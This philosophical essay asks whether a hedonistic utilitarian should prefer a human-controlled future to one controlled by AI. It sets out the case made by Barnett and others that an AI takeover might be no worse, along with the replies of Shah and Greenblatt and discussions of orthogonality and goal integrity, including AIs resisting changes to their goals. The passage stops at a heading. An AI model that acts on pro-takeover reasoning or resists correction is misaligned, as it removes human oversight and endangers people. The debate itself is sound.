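# Should a utilitarian who values only happiness care whether humans or a superintelligence produce it?

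## What a utilitarian who values only happiness is committed to

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its best-known early statement in the late eighteenth century, and Henry Sidgwick worked out its details a century later. In this theory, "happiness" means any experience that feels good, from mild relief to delight, and "suffering" means any that feels bad. Philosophers call the capacity to have such experiences sentience.

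The theory matters for artificial intelligence because machines might one day run most of the world in place of people. Someone who cares only about how much happiness there is may wonder why it should matter who runs the world. The theory commits its holder to less than people on either side of the argument tend to assume.

### Hedonism, summing and maximising

The theory combines three claims, and a person could accept any of them without the others. The first, hedonism, is that pleasant experience is the only thing good in itself and unpleasant experience the only thing bad in itself. The second, summing, is that the value of an outcome is the total happiness of everyone in it minus their total suffering. The third, the maximising rule, is that a person should do whichever available act leads to the largest sum.

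Hedonism meets the most resistance, since people seem to value truth, freedom and virtue as well as pleasant feelings. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) considered a man who chooses freedom and poverty over a comfortable servitude, though he admits the servitude would feel better. Sidgwick argued that this man prefers a certain relation between his own will and another person's, not a state of his own mind. If the man later became convinced that freedom was an illusion, he would think he had chosen wrongly, which would make no sense if he had been choosing between feelings. Sidgwick then asked readers to reflect calmly on why such relations matter, and reported that he could justify their importance only by the happiness they bring to sentient beings. He also claimed that common sense praises knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the pleasure they yield. He conceded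 that this second argument could not be conclusive, because several cultivated people he knew judged otherwise.

Two imagined cases show what a hedonist must accept. Both come from J. J. C. Smart's defense of utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), in which Bernard Williams argues the other side. The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner had implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and found that some rats would neglect food and press a lever for hours to stimulate themselves. Smart imagined people who do a full day's work and then spend the evening stimulating their own brains this way, with no ill effects and more pleasure than anything else could give them. He concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory state of society. He also imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that other beings are in torment and enjoys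 the thought. Smart preferred this universe to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but is saddened by it. A hedonist has to agree, because the first universe contains pleasure and no suffering.

Not every utilitarian goes this far. Mill thought some pleasures higher than others, and G. E. Moore thought knowledge had value whether or not anyone enjoyed it. Smart put the contrast in rough algebra, where $x$ is the pleasantness of a state of mind and $y$ and $z$ are its other merits. A hedonist like Bentham counts only $x$. Mill's view resembles the product $x \times y \times z$, which is zero when pleasantness is zero. Moore's resembles $(x+1) \times y \times z$, which can be positive even then.

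### The value of a future as a sum

Write $h_i(t)$ for how good or bad the being $i$ feels at time $t$: above zero for pleasure, below zero for pain, and exactly zero for dreamless sleep. Integrating over a life gives that being's net happiness. Adding the lives together gives the value of the future $F$:

$$V(F) = \sum_{i \in F} \int_{b_i}^{d_i} h_i(t)\, dt$$

The sum includes every sentient being $i$ that ever lives in $F$, whose life begins at $b_i$ and ends at $d_i$. Sidgwick described the same construction in words. He integrated the successive goods in a person's conscious states to get that person's good on the whole, and the goods of all sentient beings to get universal good. A being's happiness counts the same whenever it lives. Effects on distant generations may weigh less in a decision, but only because they are harder to foresee.

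All of this assumes that everyone's feelings can be measured on one scale. Sidgwick accepted that every feeling must have a positive, negative or zero quantity, and that a given amount of pain must cancel an equal amount of pleasure, or else "greatest happiness" is a mathematical absurdity. This is a strong assumption, and no instrument measures $h$. Sidgwick found it hard to compare one person's pleasures with another's, and harder to compare them with an animal's. A machine's feelings, if machines have any, would presumably be harder still to compare. Sidgwick concluded that the calculation has to be rough, but should be no rougher than necessary.

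The formula also implies that a larger population can be better even if its members are less happy on average. Ten beings who each live fifty years at an average level of 6 have a total of 3,000, while twenty who each live fifty years at a level of 4 have a total of 4,000, so the second future is better. Sidgwick drew this conclusion for population in general. He argued that we should aim for the population size at which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, which may be much larger than the size at which average happiness is highest. Philosophers now call this the total view. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, explains that on this view we can improve the world either by making existing people happier or by adding people whose lives are good. The view also gives the far future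 enormous weight, because so many beings might live in it.

Utilitarians disagree about whether adding happy beings makes a universe better. Smart could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but he did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise. The average view values a future by its happiness per being, so the two universes are equally good on that view. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for particular people, so creating a happy being does not by itself improve anything. Classical utilitarianism, the version held by Bentham and Sidgwick, includes the total view, on which the larger universe is better. The following chapters assume classical utilitarianism unless otherwise noted.

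The maximising rule needs an adjustment, because nobody can read $V$ off in advance. What a person can do is weigh the possible futures by their probabilities, given an act $a$:

$$E[V \mid a] = \sum_F P(F \mid a)\, V(F)$$

and choose the act for which this figure is highest. *Types of Utilitarianism* has a simple case. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves 100 lives in expectation, and a 50% chance of saving 150 saves 75, so the long shot is the better choice.

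The rule is a standard for judging acts, and people don't have to think about it when they act. Sidgwick pointed out that if people make the world happier when they act from affection, ambition or habit than when they aim directly at the general happiness, utilitarians should want them to act from those motives. Happiness therefore counts in full even when the person who produced it wanted something else, as when a baker who wants only money gives his customers pleasure.

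### Neutrality

The formula includes how each being feels and when, but not the being's species, who made it, or who caused the feeling. Changing any of those last three facts therefore leaves $V$ the same, as long as every $h_i(t)$ stays the same. This property is neutrality, which means that equal amounts of happiness count equally, whoever produces or feels them.

A utilitarian can escape neutrality only by changing the theory. One way is to put a weight in front of each life, say 1 for humans and one half for everything else:

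$$V_w(F) = \sum_{i \in F} w_i \int_{b_i}^{d_i} h_i(t)\, dt$$

This gives up what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as equal consideration, the principle that a benefit to one person matters just as much as a similar benefit to any other. Another way is to give up hedonism and value something besides experience for its own sake, such as the survival of human institutions. Many people would gladly make either change, but they would then be defending a different view from the one at issue here.

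Sidgwick wrote that one person's good matters exactly as much as anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for expecting more good from one individual than from another. This exception is consistent with impartiality, because a difference in the amount of good is always a reason, whoever the parties are. His sentence concerns the beings who enjoy the happiness and does not mention who produces it. He counted all sentient beings among those who enjoy it, since he thought it arbitrary to leave out any pleasure of any creature that can feel.

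Williams objected to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, of which utilitarianism is the best known. Most moral outlooks agree that it makes no difference in itself whether a harm falls on me or on you. Williams argued that consequentialists extend this impartiality from receiving harms and benefits to producing them, so that "my bringing about a certain outcome rather than someone else's producing it" makes no difference to them.

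Williams illustrated the point with a botanist called Jim, who arrives in a small South American town and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. A utilitarian will tell Jim to shoot and, Williams complained, will find the answer obvious. Williams accepted that the answer might be right, but he objected that utilitarians leave out a thought many people would have in Jim's place, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. He connected this thought with integrity, which he held that utilitarians cannot make sense of.

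A utilitarian may reply that saving nineteen lives matters more than Jim's integrity. That dispute continues, but it is about whether utilitarianism is true. Williams and his opponents agree on what the theory implies. Williams also argued that if only outcomes matter, I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do, which he called negative responsibility. A utilitarian who lets somebody else decide how the future goes is therefore still responsible for the result.

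### Who acts, who controls and who feels

Asking "which agent produces the happiness" conflates three questions. The first is who acts, meaning whose decisions and labour bring the happiness about. The second is who controls the resources, meaning who decides how the land, energy and machinery are used. The third is who feels the happiness. The answers can be, and often are, three different parties.

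Suppose a nurse at a church-run clinic gives a patient a drug that spares him an hour of severe pain. For a utilitarian who values only happiness, that relief would be worth just as much if a machine dispensed the drug, if the city council took over the clinic and stocked the same drugs, or if the patient were a dog whose pain would have been as intense and as long. Neutrality covers all three changes, though for different reasons. The actor doesn't matter because the maximising rule depends only on outcomes, the owner because ownership is not an experience, and the patient's species because every life has the same weight.

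Williams added a qualification to the example. If the nurse enjoys her work and the machine enjoys nothing, replacing her loses the happiness she got from it. A utilitarian counts that loss because her enjoyment is part of the outcome, but gives no further weight to the fact that she, rather than the machine, did the work.

Who produces the happiness still matters in practice. Suppose two charities each receive £100,000 to treat the same painful disease, and each patient benefits equally. One buys its drugs cheaply and treats 1,000 people, while the other treats 200. A utilitarian donor has five times as much reason to fund the first. She prefers it only because it treats more people, so her preference would disappear if the other charity learned to treat 1,000 people for the same sum.

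Williams's second case has the same structure, though he used it for another purpose. George, an out-of-work chemist with a family to support, objects to chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George declines, the job will go to a man without scruples, who is likely to advance the research much faster. According to Williams, utilitarians will tell George to take the job. They think it matters a great deal who fills the post, but only because of what each man would do there.

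A utilitarian who is neutral about who produces happiness values each unit of it equally. To conclude that a human future and an AI future are equally good, they would also need to know how much happiness each would produce, which is an empirical question that moral theory can't answer.

### Felt happiness and satisfied goals

Hedonistic utilitarianism can have very different implications for machines than preference utilitarianism, a closely related theory. EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, classifies both as theories on which we should maximise well-being. Hedonists take well-being to be the surplus of pleasant over unpleasant experience, while preference utilitarians take it to be the fulfilment of desires, which can happen without anyone feeling anything. For example, an astronomer may long for there to be life on some distant planet. If there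 is, but she dies without finding out, a preference utilitarian may count the fulfilment of her desire as a gain. A hedonist would not, because her experience was the same either way.

Suppose a machine pursues proofs of theorems and proves a million of them, but feels nothing. A preference utilitarian who accepts that the machine has desires could regard its success as a large amount of good, though many would say that a desire counts only if it belongs to a mind that can feel. For the hedonist, the proofs have no value apart from any pleasure they give to others. So a hedonist who is told that an AI would get what it wants still needs to know whether the AI would feel anything when it did.

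### Superintelligence, alignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, including science, strategy and persuasion. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what the humans it serves want, and unaligned if it does not. What those humans want may be good or bad, so an aligned AI serving people who care little for happiness would not aim at happiness either.

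An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, permanently decide how the world's resources are used. Aligned machines could do nearly all the work and make most daily decisions without a takeover, as long as people still decided what the work was for. A takeover also doesn't determine who feels happiness afterwards. It might be humans, animals, sentient machines, or nobody.

Smart, discussing a different question, thought that people can usually ignore the distant future in everyday decisions because the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Two parents deciding whether to have a child need not worry about the next thousand years, since other people's descendants will probably make up the numbers. Adam and Eve could not ignore the distant future, because everyone who would ever live depended on their choice, and neither could someone able to end human life altogether.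 Permanently handing over the world's resources is the same kind of choice. Its effects do not fade, so a utilitarian has to form some estimate of them, however poor the evidence.

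## The argument that it does not matter whether humans or AI control the future

A utilitarian could be indifferent, judging that a future under human control and one under AI control have about the same expected value. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), found something close to this plausible for anyone who holds the total view. He defended a related claim in a second EA Forum post in 2025.

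On the same forum, Vasco Grilo asked whether we can be confident that it would be bad for a superintelligent AI to take power from humans. He wrote that nearly everyone assumes so, but that more intelligent agents might do better than we do if there are objective moral truths. He guessed that the rise of humans had been good for the universe, though it left other animals with no say in how things go.

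Barnett wrote his posts partly in response to a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which many people cite to argue for delaying AI.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in colonising space loses potential lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. If computers around each star performed $10^{42}$ operations per second, and simulating one human mind took $10^{17}$ of them, each star could run $10^{25}$ minds and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If each mind lived for a century, a century's delay would lose about $10^{38}$ potential lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ per second. On Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion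 biological people around each star and no simulated ones, more than ten trillion potential lives are still lost for every second of delay.

These figures seem to favour speed, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. A civilisation that starts late loses a little of its future, while one that never starts loses all of it. He wrote that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The paper does not spell out the calculation, but it mentions that galaxies last for billions of years, and the figure follows from that. Suppose colonisation yields a constant amount of happiness $v$ per year for $T$ years. A delay of $D$ years loses $vD$, and raising the chance of colonisation by $\Delta p$ gains $\Delta p \, vT$. The loss equals the gain when

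$$D = \Delta p \, T = 0.01 \times 10^9 = 10^7 \text{ years}$$

if $T$ is one billion years. A longer $T$ would justify a longer delay.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. This definition doesn't mention humans, and an AI built on Earth is Earth-originating too, so a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the AIs would make far less of the universe than humans could have. His abstract equates safety with the probability that colonisation will eventually occur, and AIs could colonise space with no humans left. However, he wanted colonisation only for the sake of the worthwhile lives it would make possible, and he assumed that the colonists would have such lives. That assumption is much stronger for machines than for humans, who already feel things and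 mostly seem glad to be alive.

The forum's topic page, *Astronomical waste*, explains that writers now usually use Bostrom's phrase to mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion instead of the cost of delay. For example, Carl Shulman used it for what we would lose if a sudden asteroid impact made humanity extinct.

### How a takeover differs from an asteroid

In his 2025 post, Barnett set out what he takes to be the usual case for delaying AI. Reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technology. AI poses an existential risk, and a delay would give researchers time to reduce it. We should therefore delay AI, even if people now alive miss out on medical advances.

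Barnett objected that this case treats a takeover as if it were an asteroid. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation and leave nobody to start another. After a takeover, even one that killed every human, AIs could go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies. Put in terms that a hedonistic utilitarian could accept, the argument for indifference runs as follows:

1. The value of a future depends only on how much happiness and suffering it contains.
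2. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave an empty universe, with no further happiness.
3. An AI takeover would leave an AI civilisation, which could spread as widely as a human one.
4. A utilitarian has no inherent preference for a human civilisation over an AI civilisation.
5. We have no good evidence about which civilisation would contain more happiness.
6. Therefore the two futures have about the same expected value, and preventing a takeover does little for the long-term future.

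Barnett asserted less than this. He allowed that a utilitarian could consistently argue for delay on the grounds that AIs would not be conscious or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. He complained that people who favour delay rarely make that case. When pressed in the comments, he said he found it plausible that AI futures would be about as valuable as human ones, but that he had not tried to prove it. In a comment on the 2024 post, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful on total utilitarian grounds above 30%, and perhaps above 40%. He also thinks that AI killing everyone would be a disaster for the people alive at the time.

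Premises 1 and 4 are both forms of neutrality, and a classical utilitarian has to accept them. Premise 2 seems safe as well. The problem is the word "civilisation" in premise 3. Factories, probes and computers spread over a thousand galaxies would look like a civilisation from outside, but if none of them felt anything, the future would contain no happiness or suffering and would be worth zero, as if the asteroid had hit. Barnett is right that a takeover need not resemble an asteroid strike, but for a hedonist the two differ in value only if somebody is there afterwards to feel something. If the machines mostly suffered, the future would be worse than an empty universe.

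One commenter on the 2024 post explained why many people who fear unaligned AI would reject the word. They picture a superintelligence as a process that is extremely good at reaching its goals, and they think joy, curiosity and friendship are things that humans happen to want and such a process could do without. The commenter thought this picture was probably wrong, but anyone who holds it will deny premise 3, even if they are not partial to humans.

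### The charge of speciesism

Barnett argued that if AIs continued civilisation after a takeover, only the human genetic lineage would end, so people who think this would be uniquely catastrophic must care about the human species as a category. He called this preference speciesist, meaning that it favours some beings over others merely because of their species. He compared the replacement of humans by AI to past mass extinctions, after which complex life continued in new forms, and to the ordinary succession of generations.

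Barnett is surely right about some people. One critic replied that he was happy to value human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and that he did not fully trust utilitarianism in extreme cases. Another said it made no sense to him to care about anything other than human values. Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments, to see whether they would seem to favour an arbitrary group. A hedonist should agree with Barnett here, because a world can fall short of what humans want and still be full of happiness.

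Other critics gave reasons that have nothing to do with species. One pointed out that many people who worry about the long-term future expect it to contain emulated humans, meaning human minds that run on computers and have no genes. Barnett answered that these people were still using a slightly broader idea of the species. Another critic said that humans are valuable because they have good experiences and care about the experiences of others, and that he would prefer an AI with those qualities to one without them. Barnett asked whether the case for delay would then fail if AIs turned out to be conscious. If so, he said, its defenders ought to state openly that they are assuming AIs will not be conscious.

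The charge of speciesism does not apply to everyone who prefers human control. A hedonist can ask herself whether she would still prefer it if she learned that AIs would produce more happiness. If she would, she values something besides happiness. If she would change her mind, she may be mistaken about what AIs would do, but she is not partial to her own species. Her preference resembles that of a donor who chooses a charity because it treats more patients for the same money.

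One of Barnett's illustrations does not distinguish someone devoted to preserving the human species from a utilitarian who expects human control to produce much more happiness. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he wrote that the person devoted to the species would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, accepting billions of early deaths, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The utilitarian would make the same choice with no special attachment to humans, because on Bostrom's arithmetic a reduction of one percentage point is worth more than 10 million years of delay.

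Barnett used another imagined choice to argue that most people care less about the species than they think. In one scenario, everyone now alive gets 100 more years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonise the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. Barnett suspected most people would choose the utopia. A hedonist would too, provided the aliens were about as happy as the new humans. But Barnett stipulated that the aliens are sentient. If the successors might feel nothing, a hedonist would have to weigh a century of happiness for everyone now alive against all the happiness and suffering that might come afterwards.

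### From satisfied preferences to happiness

In the 2024 post, Barnett argued that alignment changes which preferences AIs have, but that AIs will probably satisfy their preferences either way. He concluded that aligning them does not clearly help to fill the cosmos with beings who have positive experiences, so alignment work looks roughly neutral. A preference utilitarian might accept this inference, but a hedonist cannot.

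The argument moves from satisfied preferences to positive experiences, and a hedonist needs three further claims to make that step: the AIs would feel something, their success would feel good, and their happiness, minus any suffering, would be about as great as the happiness produced under human control. A machine that proves a million theorems but feels nothing fails the first condition. Another machine might succeed at every task but fail the second condition, because a steady discomfort drives it from one task to the next and success brings it no pleasure.

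Barnett noticed part of this gap, granting that his argument would be much weaker if alignment made future beings more likely to be conscious. He spent much of the post arguing that unaligned AIs may well be conscious, whatever their goals. In 2025 he described his outlook, apart from his attachments to particular people, as functionalist and preference utilitarian. Functionalism holds that whether a mind is conscious depends on what it does, not what it is made of. He added that if future AIs turned out to have no preferences, this would undermine both the fear of takeover and many of his reasons for valuing AIs. He meant that an AI needs something like preferences to seize power, so anyone who fears a takeover already grants the premise he needs.

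This is a good reply for a preference utilitarian, provided that functional preferences are the kind that count. But a hedonist can fear an AI takeover without accepting that the AIs have value, because an AI could pursue its goals well enough to take over the world without having any experiences.

Even a preference utilitarian could reject indifference. A commenter on the 2025 post observed that existing humans overwhelmingly want humanity to continue, while unbuilt AIs want nothing and will miss nothing if nobody builds them. He compared this to a couple choosing between having a baby and getting a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would be harmed by not existing, but the couple want the baby, and that is a reason to have it. This reply depends on the claim that we do no wrong to beings by failing to create them, which is incompatible with the total view. A hedonist who accepts the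 total view must count the happiness of possible AIs in full, as Barnett says, but must also ask whether those AIs would have any happiness to count.

Some people welcome AI successors for reasons that have little to do with happiness. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that we should take pride in this as a great transition in the universe's history, from beings that reproduce to beings that are designed. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post proposed that the universe gains value from "created complexity", which might include art and trillions of diverse computing entities. A hedonist could share these hopes only if the successors were also happy.

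### Is our ignorance symmetric?

Without evidence about feelings, the case for indifference must rest on premise 5. One critic of the 2025 post told Barnett that he had made a very strong claim about the value of AI civilisation without supporting it, and could not shift the burden of proof by calling his opponents speciesist. Barnett replied that the uncertainty was entirely symmetric. He argued that an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than a human one, and that we should suspend judgment because we have little information either way. He added that if people may assert without evidence that AIs would be less utilitarian than humans, others may just as easily assert the opposite.

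But not knowing which of two things is worth more doesn't make them worth the same. Suppose somebody offers you a choice between £50 and a sealed envelope that might contain more or less than that, and you have no idea which. That is no reason to value the envelope at £50, and before choosing you would want to know who filled it and why. Premise 5 supports suspending judgment, as Barnett recommends, but not the conclusion that the futures have about the same expected value, which is itself a judgment about how much value each contains.

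We also know that humans feel pleasure and pain and that some of them try to increase the happiness of others, but we don't know whether either is true of future AIs. Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, used a toy model in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* to show why this gap in our knowledge matters. The model has a million possible sets of values, all compatible with human moral concepts, and one of them is Shah's own. Humans hold a random thousand of these sets, unaligned AIs hold a random selection of some size $S$, and each group divides its resources equally among the sets it holds.

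Shah knows that his values are among the human ones, because he holds them. They therefore receive 1/1,000 of the resources if AIs are aligned with humans. The chance that they are among the AIs' values is $S$ in a million, in which case they receive a share of $1/S$. Their expected share under AI control is

$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

regardless of $S$. Human control is a thousand times better for Shah's values, even though he assumed nothing bad about the AIs. He said that readers could put utilitarianism in place of his own values and run the same argument.

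Barnett gave two main answers. First, the next generation of humans will also draw its values afresh, so Shah should worry about them as well. Second, concern for happiness may not be a rare accident of human history. Creating good experiences seems a fairly simple aim for any being that has experiences, much as pyramids are simple structures that many human societies built. Since few humans are utilitarians, Barnett thought that AIs could easily be as utilitarian as humans, or more so.

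Shah replied that we should ask why any humans are utilitarians. He suspected that pleasure, pain and empathy were a large part of the reason, and AIs might lack these. He objected that Barnett's arguments mostly showed that nothing ruled out highly utilitarian AIs, which is a weak reason to expect them. He also used some of the arguments against Barnett's conclusion. For example, Barnett had said that AIs might not share the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the wish to keep nature wild. Shah pointed out that AIs might not share the utilitarian intuitions either, in which case they would not be utilitarians.

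They disagree about how the share of resources that humans would devote to creating happiness, $w$, compares with the share we should expect from AIs, $q$. In Shah's model, $w$ is a thousand times larger than $q$, but only because he chose a million equally likely sets of values and allowed just one of them to count. If one set in a thousand were utilitarian, the expected shares would be about equal for anyone who had not yet looked at what humans value. We therefore cannot use the model to estimate $q$, but it does show that ignorance alone does not justify setting $q$ equal to $w$. The model also leaves out happiness that is a side effect of pursuing other goals, which could be large or small in either future.

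A takeover would be evidence about the AIs' values. In the discussion of Grilo's question, one participant argued that a sufficiently nice superintelligence would understand that humans do not want to lose control, so one that took control anyway would be rather evil. A critic of Barnett's 2025 post likewise expected AIs that seize power violently to be among the less worthy successors. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an AI that cared only about total happiness might also override human wishes. Grilo said he would even accept human extinction, ideally painless, if humans had decided to stay on Earth forever and cap their energy use, since AIs could then use that energy to power happy experiences in digital minds.

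Barnett told Shah that by "unaligned" he meant only that AIs would not share the exact preferences of their makers or users, much as employees do not share all their employer's preferences. He expected companies to train such AIs to be docile and compatible with humans, whether or not alignment researchers did any work. Shah had already said that he might agree with Barnett if "unaligned" meant something like this. But AIs that permanently took control of the world's resources would not be docile, so Barnett's reasons for optimism about ordinary AIs may not apply to them.

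Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, raised a different problem in comments on the 2024 post. He thought that nearly all the value in either future would come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, because deliberate effort could produce far more value from a given amount of computing than ordinary economic activity. The comparison therefore depends on what the most altruistic and reflective agents on each side would eventually want, and he expected other reflective humans to end up closer to his own views than AIs would. Barnett replied that happiness counts the same when it is produced for selfish reasons, and asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to create good lives. Neutrality supports his first point. Greenblatt had more difficulty with the question. He admitted that he had not made a positive case for human control and that existing attempts by others were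 relatively weak.

### Whether to wait

Even if Barnett is right that our ignorance is symmetric, a utilitarian could still have a strong reason to delay. One commenter on the 2024 post argued that humans who stay in control could later hand it over to AIs if that turned out to be good, whereas a takeover is permanent.

Take a human future worth 100 and an AI future worth either 0 or 200, with equal probability. Both have an expected value of 100, so it seems not to matter which one we choose. But if people first find out which kind of AI they have, and then choose correctly, they get 100 half the time and 200 the other half, or 150 on average. They might choose badly, of course. If $r$ is the probability that they hand over to the good AI and $m$ the probability that they hand over to the worthless one, the expected value of waiting is

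$$100 + 50(r - m)$$

which is more than 100 whenever people are more likely to hand over to the good AI than to the worthless one. The cost of waiting is tiny by comparison. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

Barnett rejected this way of thinking about options because he saw no reason to make human values the final standard. Greenblatt noted that waiting helps only if the people in charge later would make reasonable choices. In the example, $r$ might be close to zero, because people who are used to running the world may never give up control, however happy the AIs would be. Barnett also argued that delay is not neutral, since it mainly makes permanent human control more likely, and human values may be worse for total happiness than the values AIs would otherwise have.

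If the two futures are equal in expectation, this objection weakens the case for waiting but does not reverse it, because never handing over control leads to the human future, which is worth 100 by assumption. Greenblatt said that if he shared Barnett's view of how humans and unaligned AIs would use resources, he would be excited about persuading humanity to pass most of its resources to an AI successor with moral views that people could broadly agree were good. On that view, both an accidental takeover and ordinary human control would waste most of what was possible. Grilo similarly thought we should align superintelligence with impartial value instead of human value, though he thought this was probably harder and would therefore need more time.

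Barnett's remaining reason against delay concerns people alive now. In a comment on his 2025 post, he supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. If AI-driven medicine could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million avoidable deaths, or around 8.3% of the world's population, to reduce everyone's risk of death by one percentage point. His critic agreed that pausing would be a mistake if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point per year and future lives counted for nothing, though he expected a larger reduction. In a later paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation that could give a patient many more years of better health. He finds that existing people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon,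 even on very pessimistic assumptions.

Someone who holds the total view must give weight to future lives. On Bostrom's cautious figures, $10^{23}$ people could live at any one time, which comes to $10^{30}$ century-long lives over a billion years. If a human future would be better than an AI future by only one part in a thousand, a pause that cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point would be worth $10^{25}$ lives in expectation, compared with the 680 million in Barnett's example. So even a slight difference between the two futures would outweigh everything that happens to people now alive.

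Barnett would not act on a difference that small. He warned that if a 51% chance of being right were enough to justify a pause, we would keep changing course in response to fragile analysis. He preferred to focus on effects we can estimate with some confidence, which in his view favour faster development. That caution is sensible if nobody can estimate the far future, but anyone who believes this also has no grounds for calling the two futures equal.

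## Whether a superintelligence would aim at happiness

Greenblatt expected nearly all the value in either future to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. If he is right, the value of an AI future depends mainly on whether the AIs in charge would aim to create happiness. A superintelligence might do so because it worked out for itself that happiness is good, because it absorbed a concern for happiness from the human writing it learned from, or because its makers gave it that goal.

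In each case happiness would have to be a final goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake. An AI that keeps customers happy because happy customers spend more has money as its final goal, and it would stop trying to make them happy if unhappy customers spent more.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward in *The Superintelligent Will*, is an objection to the hope that a superintelligence would discover the value of happiness. It holds that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples include counting grains of sand and making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, compare the thesis to a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. Chess computers would all lie on one line, because they share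 the goal of winning and differ only in how well they play. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions, which Müller and Cannon take to be paradoxical cases, such as a goal that requires an AI to become less intelligent.

"Intelligence" here means skill at finding effective means to whatever ends an agent has. The fact that chess is a trivial thing to care about does not make a chess program less intelligent in this sense. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, a later defence of the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, and likens the thesis to David Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent.

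The orthogonality thesis also allows for a superintelligence that wants only happiness, but it implies nothing about which goals are likely. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, stresses the same limit. Bostrom supposes that programmers could give a superintelligence final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else, and he relies on this possibility when he answers critics. If he is right, we cannot infer from an AI's intelligence that it will want happiness.

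Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find kindness useful, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for it. An AI that finds kindness useful, for example, has no reason to stay kind once it no longer needs anyone's help.

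### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

Suppose an AI has one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider whether happiness would be a better goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explained why such an AI would probably not change, though he used the preservation of ecosystems as the rival goal. To compare two goals, the AI needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another. It has not changed its goal yet, so its only standard is the number of paperclips. If $N$ is the number of paperclips that will ever exist, the AI will adopt the new goal only if

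$$E[N \mid \text{switch}] > E[N \mid \text{keep}]$$

If an AI that valued only paperclips switched to valuing happiness, it would spend its iron and energy on happy beings and make few paperclips. If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a million from switching, it will keep its goal. It may fully understand what happiness is and how much of it a switch would create, but neither fact increases $N$, the number of paperclips.

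For the same reason, the AI would resist people's attempts to change its goal. Häggström calls this goal integrity. He lists it with self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources among the things that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would find useful, whatever its final goal.

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why such an intelligent AI could not see that another goal was worthier than making paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI which did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better by some deeper standard.

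He allows exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the captor's goal, and promises to maintain $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser expects more paperclips from obeying, so it rewrites its own goal. An AI that wanted happiness could convert others in this way, but somebody would have to build that AI first.

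People, unlike the paperclip maximiser, seem to revise their deepest goals. The philosopher Leonard Dung offers two explanations in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Perhaps our real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. Or perhaps humans differ from AIs, whose goals may come from a training process that does not depend on their reasoning. Häggström suspects that people change their goals partly because they have no clear view of what they want. He sees the maximiser's rigidity as resolve rather than stupidity, and his nearest human example is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

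All this applies to an agent with a single, stable final goal, which future AIs may not have. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, points out that current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences, and that human preferences are far more firmly rooted. An AI with several competing goals has no single standard for judging a change to them, so reflection might change how it weighs them. It would be more likely to end up favouring happiness if happiness were already one of its goals.

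### Müller and Cannon's objection

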